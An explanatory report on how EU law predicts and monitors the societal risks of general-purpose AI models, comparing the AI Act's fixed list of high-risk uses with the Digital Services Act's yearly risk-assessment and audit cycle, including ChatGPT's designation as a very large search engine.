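# Predicting and Monitoring the Societal Risks of General-Purpose AI Models

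## General-purpose models and the idea of a risk list

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can perform many different tasks, such as drafting a letter, translating it, marking a school essay or writing software. Predicting the societal risks of such models means estimating, before release, what harm their combined use may do to large numbers of people or to shared institutions. Monitoring means measuring that harm once the models are in use. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how much of either is possible. The dispute has gone furthest in the European Union (EU), where the AI Act began in 2021 as a law about particular uses of AI and legislators had to extend it to general-purpose models midway through the negotiations.

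### What makes a model general-purpose

Older AI models were each built for one task. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) describe how engineers from the mid-2000s trained each model on examples that people had labelled for its task, and needed new examples and a new model for the next task. These models could be very narrow, such as a brain tumour detector that performed well on scans from one medical centre but significantly worse on similar scans from another. In the 2010s engineers learned to adapt a trained model to a new task without starting again. Since about 2020 developers have trained single models on so much text, code and imagery that one model can serve a wide range of applications.

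That training is not aimed at any particular use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, gives the example of a language model rewarded during training for predicting the next word in a sequence. The developer wants a helpful product, but the mathematical goal is only to predict the next word, and the same process produces the ability to summarise a contract, explain a diagnosis or write a limerick.

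The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the EU AI Act's definitions, describes a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different products. The definition gives no number for "significant" or "wide", and Gstrein and colleagues expect it to need further interpretation. The Act also distinguishes the model, which is the trained core, from the system, which adds whatever people need to use the model, such as a chat window. ChatGPT is a general-purpose AI system, and the language model underneath it is a general-purpose AI model.

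### From provider to end user

One model can reach people by several routes at once. Suppose a company sells access to a language model it has trained. A software firm builds the model into a recruitment product, which a hospital buys to sort applications for nursing posts. Meanwhile, someone asks a chatbot that runs on the same model whether two medicines are safe to take together.

Under the AI Act, the company that trained the model is its *provider*. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, for money or free of charge. The software firm is a *downstream provider* because it builds the model into its own system. The hospital is a *deployer*, an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. The person at home is not a deployer, because the Commission's text excludes personal, non-professional use from that definition,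 and is usually called the end user. The applicants for the nursing posts don't use the system, but they may be refused a job because of it.

The customers of the company at the head of this chain decide whether to use the model for nursing applications or medicines, often only when they type a question. Bengio and colleagues use the term "open-ended domains" for settings with so many possible situations that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every way people might use a system. Even after release, the provider has incomplete information about how people use the model. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can in principle see the questions, but the hospital knows what the answers were for and what happened next, and Bengio and colleagues say that information sharing among developers, deployers and infrastructure companies is fragmented. If a provider publishes the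 model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, anyone can download and run a copy out of the provider's sight, and the provider cannot recall it.

A small number of models underpin products in healthcare, finance and education, so a weakness in one model can affect all the products built on it, across sectors whose regulators may seldom talk to each other.

### Hazard, risk and societal risk

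Safety specialists distinguish a hazard from a risk. Bengio and colleagues use *hazard* to mean any event or activity that could cause harm. *Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and the AI Act defines it in essentially the same way. A chatbot's tendency to invent drug doses is a hazard. The size of the risk depends on how often the chatbot invents a dose, how often somebody acts on it, and how ill that person becomes.

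For a technology in mass use a further quantity matters, namely the amount of use. If *N* is the number of uses in a given period, *p* the probability that a use ends in harm and *s* the average severity of that harm, then the expected total is

*N* × *p* × *s*.

A very small *p* and a very small *s* can still give a large total. Take a chatbot that gives the wrong closing time for a pharmacy, so that somebody walks there for nothing and loses ten minutes. No regulator would open a file on it. But Bengio and colleagues put the number of people who use leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more, and if one in a hundred of them lost ten minutes a week in this way, the loss would come to about 1.2 million hours, or the full working week of some 29,000 people. (The one in a hundred and the ten minutes are invented for the illustration.)

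OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot in about 0.15% of the people who used it in a given week, a figure that Bengio and colleagues cite. Among 700 million users, that would be slightly more than a million people, so a percentage that looks negligible in a test report may matter to a health ministry. Attachment is not in itself harm, and the figure does not show how many of these people are worse off for it.

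*Societal risk* is possible harm to many people, or to shared institutions, from the total use of a technology. It depends on more than the number of individual harms. If a model makes a hundred thousand unrelated mistakes, people will notice and correct many of them, but if it gives a hundred thousand voters the same wrong registration deadline, the mistakes add up and may harm an election. Some harms to institutions have no identifiable victim. Each pupil who hands in a machine-written essay gets a better mark, but everybody's marks become worth less. How far small individual effects add up in this way is poorly understood. Bengio and colleagues discuss whether a gradual loss of people's capacity to decide for themselves could spread through economic and political systems. They call this possibility highly speculative, partly because researchers lack methods for measuring such aggregate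 effects.

### The four tiers of 2021

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's public release. The Act would sort uses of AI by how dangerous they are and assign duties accordingly. The Commission's press release from that day, *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), sets out four tiers.

| Tier | Examples from 2021 | Consequence |
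|---|---|---|
| Prohibited ("unacceptable risk") | Social scoring by governments; talking toys that encourage children to behave dangerously | Ban |
| High-risk | Software that scores exams, sorts job applications or rates credit | Strict duties before sale, including risk assessment, good data, activity logs and human oversight |
| Transparency duties ("limited risk") | Chatbots | Users should know that they are dealing with a machine |
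| Minimal risk | Spam filters, AI in video games | No new duties |

The Commission expected the vast majority of AI systems to belong in the bottom row. Its *Explanatory Memorandum*, which accompanied the legal text, lists only three levels, with low and minimal risk grouped together and the transparency duties under a separate title, but the Commission still uses the four-level picture. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its *intended purpose*, the use the provider specifies for it, and on whether that use appears in Annex III, a fixed list of sensitive areas such as education, employment and policing.

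The law now in force keeps the tiers, with additions. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices. The latest prohibition, which takes effect in December 2026, covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while the Parliament and the member states were still working on the Commission's 2021 draft. By January 2023, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Under the draft's logic it was a chatbot, and its provider would have had to do little more than tell users they were dealing with a machine. Yet it could also mark exams or rank job applications, two of the Commission's examples of high-risk uses, although OpenAI had not built it for either. Classifying it as high-risk because somebody might use it that way would have imposed strict duties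 even on ordinary uses such as writing recipes and birthday poems. But if it had stayed in the transparency tier, the model behind thousands of possible high-risk uses would have escaped scrutiny until one of them began. *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2023) drew attention to this difficulty within three months of the release.

Gstrein and colleagues recount that the Parliament's draft of June 2023 was the first to take full account of general-purpose AI, that several governments resisted parts of it, and that negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session. The negotiators kept the tiers for uses and added separate duties for general-purpose models themselves. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the heaviest fall on models with "systemic risk".

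### Three meanings of "systemic risk"

That phrase causes a good deal of confusion, because two EU laws and the leading international review of the science each use it differently.

The Commission's text describes systemic risk under the AI Act as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the chain from provider to user, and it must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The capability threshold rises as the most advanced models improve. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that legislators have thereby built uncertainty into the law instead of resolving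 it, and calls systemic risk a "flexible yet uncertain legal category".

The systemic-risk rules of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or a tenth of the population, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). Article 34 of the act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), requires these companies to assess the systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must do so at least once a year, and also before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The law sets out these risks by subject and includes no measure of capability. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* summarises the subjects as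 illegal content, fundamental rights, public security, elections and civic debate, public health, wellbeing and the safety of minors, and calls the list broad and ambiguous.

Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" in almost the opposite sense to the AI Act. They define systemic risks as arising from the way widespread AI changes behaviour, organisations and social structures, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". They discuss two such risks, effects on the labour market and effects on human autonomy.

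Two cases show how much definitions of "systemic risk" differ. If an advanced model could help a novice make a biological weapon, that would fit the AI Act's definition well, but Bengio and colleagues classify it as malicious use rather than systemic risk. The second case is a companion app, a chatbot designed for emotionally engaging conversation, that runs on a modest model and leaves many of its users lonelier. Bengio and colleagues would count that as a systemic risk. Under the AI Act it would probably not qualify, because the harm does not depend on the most advanced capabilities. Under the Digital Services Act, it would depend on whether the app was part of a large enough platform or search engine. "Societal risk" is the wider term and covers both cases.

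### Four answers

It is widely accepted that general-purpose models can do harm their makers did not foresee, but people disagree about how and when to respond. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

Defenders of fixed lists want legislators to name dangerous uses in advance and attach strict duties to them. Advocates of regular monitoring would require providers of very large models to check regularly for harm to individuals and society, and to reduce any they find. Supporters of capability thresholds would test models and require extra safeguards for those that reach a set level of capability in a few fields where the damage could be extreme, such as biological weapons. Others want governments to regulate only when there is evidence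 of actual harm, and meanwhile to focus on helping society withstand and recover from it.

These camps disagree about facts as well as principles. They disagree about whether anyone can predict a model's societal risks before its release, how often models state falsehoods, how much people rely on the wrong answers, and whether AI has increased disinformation as many people forecast. They also disagree about what monitoring could measure when the companies being monitored hold so much of the relevant information, and whether a regulator or an outside researcher can check a company's report that it has found no problems.

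## The case for fixed lists of high-risk uses

Annex III, the AI Act's fixed list of high-risk uses, has 25 entries in eight areas, from marking exams to examining asylum applications. Its defenders argue that a legislature can identify the decisions in which a mistake does most damage to a person's life, though they accept that it can't foresee every harm. They also argue that these decisions change far more slowly than software does. Employers, for example, rejected good applicants for bad reasons long before anyone automated hiring decisions.

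A list also lets companies know their duties in advance. A firm considering selling exam-marking software can find exam marking listed under education and work out the cost of compliance before it writes any code. It could not do the same with a general duty to avoid harming society. The European Commission gave legal certainty for investors as one aim of its 2021 proposal, and promised to intervene only where there was a justified cause for concern or where one could be expected soon.

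The European Commission expects most AI systems to fall outside the list and so face few new duties. Defenders also argue that the party closest to the harm should be responsible for it. A hospital that uses software to rank job applications can check the ranking against the applications and call a candidate whose career break the software misread, while the company that trained the model sees neither the ranking nor the applications.

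Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) made an early and detailed version of the argument in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, first posted in February 2023, little more than two months after ChatGPT's release. The member states' governments had just proposed to extend high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that somebody might put to a high-risk use. A developer would then have had to work out what could go wrong, and for whom, in every such use. Hacker and colleagues thought this close to impossible. Annex III now lists 25 uses, which makes 675 combinations across 27 countries with different labour laws and benefit systems, even before counting differences between organisations such as hospitals and haulage firms. Much of the work would also be wasted, because many people use the models only for harmless tasks such as writing a birthday invitation. They concluded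 that regulation should concentrate on concrete high-risk applications, and that the heavier duties should fall on those who adapt or use a model for such a purpose.

Hacker and colleagues would put the list at the centre of the law, but they would also regulate the models themselves. In the published version of their paper, they propose minimum standards for all large generative models, high-risk duties for high-risk uses, and cooperation between the companies along the chain. They would also extend to these models the Digital Services Act's procedure for illegal content, under which a company must act on notices from the public and give priority to those from recognised organisations.

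### One chatbot, two tasks

Suppose a hospital manager asks an ordinary chatbot to write a film review for the staff newsletter, then pastes forty applications for a nursing post into the same chat and asks for the best five. The AI Act treats these two requests very differently, even though the same model handles both.

Classification starts with the intended purpose, which a provider sets out in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The law firm Gowling WLG, summarizing the Commission's draft guidelines, calls this concept critical and often underdeveloped. The chatbot's provider offers a general assistant and doesn't mention hiring, so the product is initially outside the high-risk class.

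An AI system can fall into that class in two ways. It can be part of a product already subject to safety law, such as a medical device, if the AI's failure could injure someone and the product needs an outside inspection. It can also have a use listed in Annex III. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, which reproduces the amended legal text, shows recruitment at point 4(a), including systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The annex doesn't mention film reviews, so the first request brings no high-risk duties, but the second is clearly covered.

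A use on the list may still escape. The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out an exemption, in paragraph 3, for systems that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It is open to a system that does one of four things:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
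- it prepares the ground for an assessment.

A tool that only converts the forty CVs to one format would probably qualify as a narrow procedural task. The manager might say that her ranking was preparatory too, because she makes the final choice. But the exemption never covers profiling, which in EU law means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example their likely performance at work. Ranking applicants is profiling. A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasons before the product goes on sale, register the system, and show the reasons to the authorities on request.

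Under Article 25, any person or organisation that changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The hospital would have to manage the risks, keep technical documentation, arrange human oversight and assess the system's conformity with the law, much as if it had built a recruitment product itself. A hospital that routinely ranked applicants this way would find it hard to deny that it had changed the system's purpose, though it is debatable whether a single afternoon's prompt would do so.

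The original company is then no longer the provider of that system. The AI Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026 (formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026)), requires the company to give the new provider adequate documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow technical access for testing. These obligations do not apply if the company has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use may therefore leave the hospital responsible for all of a provider's duties without the original company's documentation.

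This weakens the claim that responsibility belongs with whoever is nearest the harm. The hospital is nearest to the applicants. It can see that the chatbot ranked a good nurse thirty-eighth, but not what in the model's training produced that result. Hacker and colleagues had already pointed out that small organisations may be unable to meet such duties and that they need data only the developer holds. A software firm that builds a recruitment product on a licensed model is in a better position, because the law requires a written agreement on the information and access its supplier must provide. The Omnibus also made breaches of these cooperation duties punishable by fines.

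Classifying systems by intended purpose has another limit, which matters more for societal risk. Annex III covers systems *intended* to influence how people vote. It therefore doesn't cover a general chatbot that mistakenly gives a hundred thousand voters the wrong registration deadline, although this could do more damage than an ineffective campaign tool. Companion apps are not listed either, unless they also have a listed use, such as recognising emotions. Adding entries would help only with harms that follow from a use somebody has specified.

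### Duties that have yet to begin

The hospital has none of these provider duties in December 2026 because the high-risk rules do not yet apply. They were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to safety law. A seller of recruitment software will first have to comply more than six and a half years after the Commission's proposal.

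The European Parliament and Council give two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that would tell companies how to meet the requirements were late, and the national authorities that would supervise companies were not set up on time. The Commission's guidance on classification was also late. Article 6 required it by 2 February 2026, with a full set of practical examples, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) date from May.

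Systems already on the market get even more time. A company that lawfully sells a recruitment tool before the rules begin can keep selling the same type and model without new duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

A defender can fairly reply that the delay came from settling the engineering detail behind words such as "accuracy" and "human oversight", which any other form of regulation would need too. Legislators had no trouble deciding that recruitment belonged on the list. Still, the delay weakens the promise that firms know their duties in advance. For five years, sellers of recruitment software have known that they would have duties, but not exactly what would satisfy them.

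### How the list can change

The drafters expected to miss things, and Article 7 allows the Commission to amend Annex III by *delegated act*, a legal measure it adopts itself under a power given by the legislators. Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, and can extend that period by another three. This is quick by EU standards, given that the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to signature.

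The Commission can add a use only if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. It must consider, among other things, how widely people use the system, what harm it has already caused, whether those affected can opt out, and whether the result is reversible. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) describes the test as a demonstrable risk comparable to those on the list, "not merely technological novelty or public concern". The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk.

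The Commission cannot add a ninth area or a prohibition in this way, because both need new legislation. Under *Article 112*, it must consider once a year whether the high-risk uses and the prohibitions need amending, but its first review of the areas themselves is not due until August 2028.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the Commission adopted the first yearly report on 20 May 2026. To prepare it, the Commission questioned the member states, consulted the public and companies, and analysed databases of AI incidents. At a May 2025 meeting on the prohibitions, most of the member states present saw no need to change them, and many said the same of Annex III at other meetings that spring. Their main reason was lack of experience, since the high-risk rules did not yet apply and nobody was enforcing the prohibitions. One government suggested banning AI systems designed to make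 or spread malware. The Commission thought that other EU laws already covered most of that risk, and put the idea aside for further monitoring.

On that reasoning, delaying the rules also delays the evidence for improving them. Experience of how Annex III works in practice will start to accumulate in December 2027 at the earliest. The governments the Commission consulted preferred to wait for that experience, but the Commission does not have to, because harm that has already occurred counts under Article 7 whether or not the rules were in force.

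### A test of speed

"Nudification" apps turn an ordinary photograph into a realistic nude image without the consent of the person in it. They are a hard test for the list because the harm is severe, the victims are easy to identify, and almost nobody defends the use. The Act as adopted in 2024 did not list these apps among its prohibited practices or in any of its eight high-risk areas. Its rules on marking AI-generated content would have applied, but labeling a nude image as artificial does little to help the woman it depicts.

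| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2025 | Most member states at a consultation see no need to amend the prohibitions |
| July 2025 | The EU's voluntary Code of Practice names non-consensual intimate images as an example of a risk |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the AI Omnibus |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts its amendments |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament adopts the final text agreed with the member states |
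| 24 July 2026 | The Omnibus appears in the Official Journal |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on nudification begins to apply |

The parliamentary dates come from the European Parliament (2026). Nearly 17 months passed between the Code and the ban, and even that depended on some luck, because a suitable bill was already on its way through Parliament. The Commission had proposed that bill, the Omnibus, mainly to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it. A separate law would have needed its own proposal.

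The gap is hard to blame on a lack of foresight. In May 2024, a month before they signed the AI Act, the same institutions adopted a directive on violence against women that requires member states to criminalise publishing fabricated intimate images. But the law placed no duty on the companies that made the tools. The directive is aimed at the person who publishes the picture. The Code, which followed a year later and is available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is addressed to providers of the most advanced models, so a small nudification site would have had no reason to sign it. Signatories undertook to draw on the Code's example of such images when compiling their own list of possible risks. However, the Code follows the AI Act in tying systemic risk to the most advanced models, and much weaker software can undress a photograph. The four risks that every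 signatory must assess do not include such images.

Naming a risk is admittedly a weak kind of foresight. An entry among some twenty examples does not predict how many images people will make, with which products, or how soon. Such a forecast might have moved governments to act earlier, but a legal duty would still have been needed to require action. The yearly review is no substitute for that duty, because Article 112 requires the Commission only to consider amendments, not to make them. This case is a good example for critics who say that lists take effect too late.

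The ban does not depend only on a system's intended purpose. It applies to providers whose systems are meant to make such images. It also applies when the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can obtain without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent them and to correct reported misuse. A company that intended its image generator for greeting cards can therefore break the law by failing to add such safeguards. The European Parliament and Council suggest filters, refusal training and abuse detection, as well as the notice procedure that Hacker and colleagues recommended for generative models in 2023. Harmless related uses remain lawful, including cartoons, medical images and virtual fitting rooms that do not expose intimate parts.

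For organisations that use AI, the ban covers only deliberate use. A teenager who uses AI at home to make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph is not a deployer under the Act, so his case falls under criminal law.

This wording extends the ban's reach but makes its application somewhat less certain. A provider can tell at once whether it sells recruitment software, but it may learn only from a regulator or a court whether its safeguards were "reasonable and adequate". The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced the start of the ban on 2 December. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU a day later, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), though the first days offer little guidance on how well the ban will work.

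## The case for regular monitoring of systemic risks

A fixed list of uses works only if somebody can say what a system is for. In February 2023, while the AI Act was still a draft, Helberger and Diakopoulos argued that nobody could say what ChatGPT was for, and that its provider should instead have to check regularly for harm. Helberger works at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, and Diakopoulos studies communication and computer science at Northwestern University. Their short essay contains three arguments, each with a proposal.

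### Too late, or too much

The draft Act classified systems by intended purpose, but a chatbot's provider has no particular purpose in mind, so in practice the organisation that uses the chatbot decides its purpose. Part of the risk to society also comes from private end users, whom the Act largely leaves out.

Helberger and Diakopoulos saw two ways to read the draft and found problems with both. If the strict duties began only when somebody put the model to a high-risk use, they would come too late. Any bias or unlawfully collected material in the training data would already have shaped the model and would affect every product built on it. The provider would have had almost no incentive to deal with the problem earlier, because the draft let it avoid the high-risk rules by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. If every such model instead counted as high-risk because somebody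 might use it that way, the law would over-regulate.

Hacker, Engel and Mauer described much the same dilemma that month and wanted the heavier duties to apply to specific high-risk uses. The disagreement is largely about where faults originate and who can fix them. A hospital can stop using a biased ranking of job applicants, but only the developer can retrain the model that produced it.

Helberger and Diakopoulos proposed a "general-risk" category for general-purpose AI, with duties suited to it. One duty would address "extraction fairness", their term for whether developers may train models on other people's work on a vast scale without asking, crediting or paying them. Legislators partly did this in December 2023, when they set separate duties for general-purpose models. But a narrower version of the opt-out remains, because a company that clearly rules out high-risk uses does not have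 to share its documentation.

### Risks that nobody has listed

The second argument is based on the number of users and the variety of their uses. Helberger and Diakopoulos thought it "simply impossible to predict" what risks would follow when 100 million people were already using ChatGPT. They pointed to the European Parliament's latest attempt to predict them, in which members had reportedly suggested adding to the high-risk list machine-written text that readers could mistake for a person's, and deepfakes, which show people saying or doing things that never happened. Both additions were based on the assumption that the main danger is a lack of authenticity.

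The two authors suspected that other dangers might matter more, including factual mistakes, overreliance on the chatbot's legal expertise, answers that users cannot verify, and disinformation that anyone can easily amplify. They also named threats to privacy, creativity and cybersecurity, and a "melt-down of regulatory authorities" faced with more cases than they could handle.

The eight risks can be named and still be unpredictable, because a person can name a kind of harm without knowing whether it will be large or trivial. Somebody has to measure it to find out. Helberger and Diakopoulos therefore advised against hurriedly adding new risk areas to Annex III, which is hard to change. They proposed that providers of very large generative models should regularly monitor and reduce systemic risks, as the Digital Services Act already required of very large platforms and search engines.

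### Terms of use as private risk lists

If the law leaves a model's purpose open, the provider and customer have to settle it by contract. Helberger and Diakopoulos found that providers had already begun to write their own risk lists. OpenAI's terms placed special obligations on customers who wanted the model for "greater risk" uses, including healthcare, therapy, coaching, finance and news. The AI Act's draft list did not cover all of these. The terms of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, banned far more uses than the Act did, including defamation, harassment and the interpretation of medical results.

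The paper described such terms as useful, but identified the usual problems with rules that one party writes. The provider knows more about the model than its customers do, has more bargaining power, and has a legal incentive to push liability on to them. If each company keeps its own list, the law also loses some of the certainty that a common list was supposed to bring. The draft did not require the terms to be fair or adequate. The paper's third proposal was that regulators should scrutinise them.

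The think tank Open Future was more hopeful about private rules. Its *Helberger and Diakopoulos on the AI Act and ChatGPT* (2023) suggested that licences with conditions of use could help to govern openly available models alongside the law. A company can add a use to such a licence in an afternoon, which is a clear advantage over Annex III. But it can delete one just as quickly, and once people have downloaded a model, the company has little means of seeing whether they keep to the conditions.

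### One turn of the yearly cycle

The Digital Services Act's monitoring duty is the first step of a cycle that very large services must repeat every year. The wrong voter-registration deadline, which Annex III does not cover because nobody intended it, shows how the cycle is meant to work. Suppose a search engine with enough users starts giving this deadline in its answers.

Under the legal text in Prighter's *Article 34 Risk assessment*, the company must consider "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on elections, whether or not anyone intended them. It must weigh the severity and probability of the risk and examine how its algorithms, moderation, terms of use, advertising and data practices affect it. It must also take account of regional and linguistic differences, so an assessment based on English answers is not enough if the wrong date appears only in Estonian ones.

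The duty to assess critical new features before launch has already had an effect. According to DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports*, TikTok withdrew its Lite Rewards programme from the EU after the Commission opened proceedings over a missing assessment. The duty covered the programme even though the law did not specifically list reward programmes.

The company must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. Prighter's *Article 35 Mitigation of risks* gives eleven kinds of measure as examples, including redesigning the service, changing its terms, testing algorithms, verifying users' ages and marking deepfakes. The company chooses which measures to use. It might put the electoral authority's page above every answer about voter registration. It could also refuse all questions about elections, but the law requires it to consider how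 its measures affect fundamental rights, and a blanket refusal would restrict access to information.

At least once a year, an outside organisation audits the company's compliance, at the company's expense and with access to its data and premises. Under the rules in Prighter's *Article 37 Independent audit*, the auditor must not have sold the company other services on the same matters in the preceding twelve months, audit it for more than ten years running, or take a fee that depends on the result. The opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is anything other than "positive", the company has one month to say how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it will not. The company chooses the auditor, a weakness that Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) briefly mentions in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*.

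Within three months of receiving the audit report, the company must publish it along with its risk assessment results and a description of its measures. According to Prighter's *Article 42 Transparency reporting obligations*, the company may remove confidential details and anything that could endanger security or harm users, but regulators receive the full version and the reasons for each cut. The European Commission says companies may redact only in exceptional cases, should visibly black out the text rather than delete it, and cannot claim confidentiality for a whole report.

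The cycle also requires a company to examine whether its terms of use, and how it enforces them, affect each risk. An auditor then checks the company's work. For the services the cycle covers, this partly achieves the third proposal of 2023.

### The general argument for leashes

Legal scholars call this kind of law *management-based regulation*. The regulator requires each firm to find its own risks, plan against them, carry out the plan, check the outcome and start again, rather than prescribing a design or a result. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) makes the general case for applying it to AI. The paper compares guardrails, which keep traffic on a road whose course the builders already know, with leashes. AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for a regulator to know the course. Management-based regulation is more like a leash, which leaves room to move but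 requires a person to hold the other end.

They argue that to write a fixed rule, a regulator must know which conduct causes the harm. A ban on using race as a variable, for instance, can fail to prevent discrimination because a model can learn to discriminate from postcodes that correlate with race. The ban may even stop developers from detecting the problem. The firm is better placed than the regulator to find such problems, so the law should require the firm to look for them.

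Coglianese and Crum cite evidence from other industries. Toxic air pollution fell in American states that required factories to plan for pollution prevention, and foodborne illness declined after food producers had to identify and control the points where contamination could occur. These results are encouraging, but both involved harms that could be measured. There is no agreed unit for measuring damage to civic debate, so the results may not carry over to the harms that concern a government most.

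Coglianese and Crum see leashes and fixed rules as compatible. Where a risk is well understood, they would allow a precise rule, such as requiring a chatbot to give a crisis helpline's number to users who ask about self-harm. They also classify much of the AI Act as management-based, because providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risk continuously. The dispute between lists and monitoring is therefore partly about who must do this. Under Annex III, that depends on what a system is for, and under the Digital Services Act, on how many people use the service.

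They also warn that firms may "go through the motions" when writing their analyses and plans, and they consider some form of outside auditing necessary to prevent this.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which places it under the Digital Services Act's strictest duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Helberger and Diakopoulos had suggested that law as a model three and a half years earlier. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

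The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function averaged 159.1 million in the six months to 31 March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. The newest figure, from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, is about 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) reports that the average had already reached 120.4 million a year earlier. Regular monitoring can also start late, because ChatGPT search had more than two and a half times the threshold number of users eleven months before the Commission acted.

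The public will wait longer still, because the Commission's guidance requires companies to publish an assessment only alongside an audit, and the first audit is due a year after the duties begin. Companies can therefore leave the first assessment unpublished, although the Commission encourages them to release it. The same intervals give the following approximate dates for ChatGPT.

| Step | First 19 services | ChatGPT |
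|---|---|---|
| Designation | April 2023 | 31 August 2026 |
| Duties begin, first assessment due | August 2023 | January 2027 |
| First audit report due | August to September 2024 | January 2028 |
| First compulsory publication | By early December 2024 | By April 2028 |

Unless OpenAI publishes a risk assessment of ChatGPT earlier, the public may have to wait until more than five years after the product's release to read one.

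It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the assessment must cover. The user figures count only people who use its search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that most people experience ChatGPT as a chat, which does not necessarily search the web. The Commission calls the product a "hybrid service". Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, gives an example based on Politico's reporting. The act should apply when a user asks for the names of the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply when the same user goes on to discuss whom to vote for, even though misinformation could surface there as well.

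Vermeulen and Lemoine give two arguments for wider coverage. Article 34 extends to a service's "related systems", and they think there is a case that the chat function is one. Even if that argument fails, they say, OpenAI will have to examine how the model's design and training affect the answers its search function gives. They also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging, which is a precedent against wider coverage.

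Six months before the designation, Lorente and Gardhouse argued that a model like ChatGPT should count as a search engine because of its function, whether or not it goes online for a particular answer. They reasoned that even when it answers from memory, it draws on much of the internet, compressed into its parameters, and meets the same need for information as a search engine. They would also treat ChatGPT as part platform, because it stores what users type and offers custom versions of the chatbot.

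The functional argument faces an obstacle in the legal definition of a search engine, which requires that users can search "in principle, all websites". A model that answers from memory doesn't search any websites. Treating a chatbot as a platform is also difficult, as Stan explains, because platform law protects companies from liability for material that other people upload. Applying that law to a chatbot would imply that the model's output is somebody else's content.

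The uncertainty matters in practice because users seldom consider the law when choosing between the two modes. If two people ask ChatGPT for the registration deadline, it may look the date up for one and answer the other from memory. If both get the wrong date, both may miss their chance to vote, but perhaps only one of the errors belongs in OpenAI's assessment. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches for 46% of queries, which would leave more than half in doubt.

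Even a generous reading of the Digital Services Act would not give Helberger and Diakopoulos everything they asked for, because the Act regulates very large services and they wanted obligations on the providers of very large models. When OpenAI sells a software firm access to the model behind a designated service, the designation does not cover the firm's recruitment product. Olaizola Rosenblat observes that the Commission is applying fixed definitions to services that have changed considerably since legislators wrote those definitions. Helberger and Diakopoulos had earlier made a similar complaint about the AI Act's categories.

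### Four broad categories

Article 34 also lists four groups of risks, ranging from illegal content to harm to wellbeing. A sceptic may fairly object that no list can include unpredictable risks.

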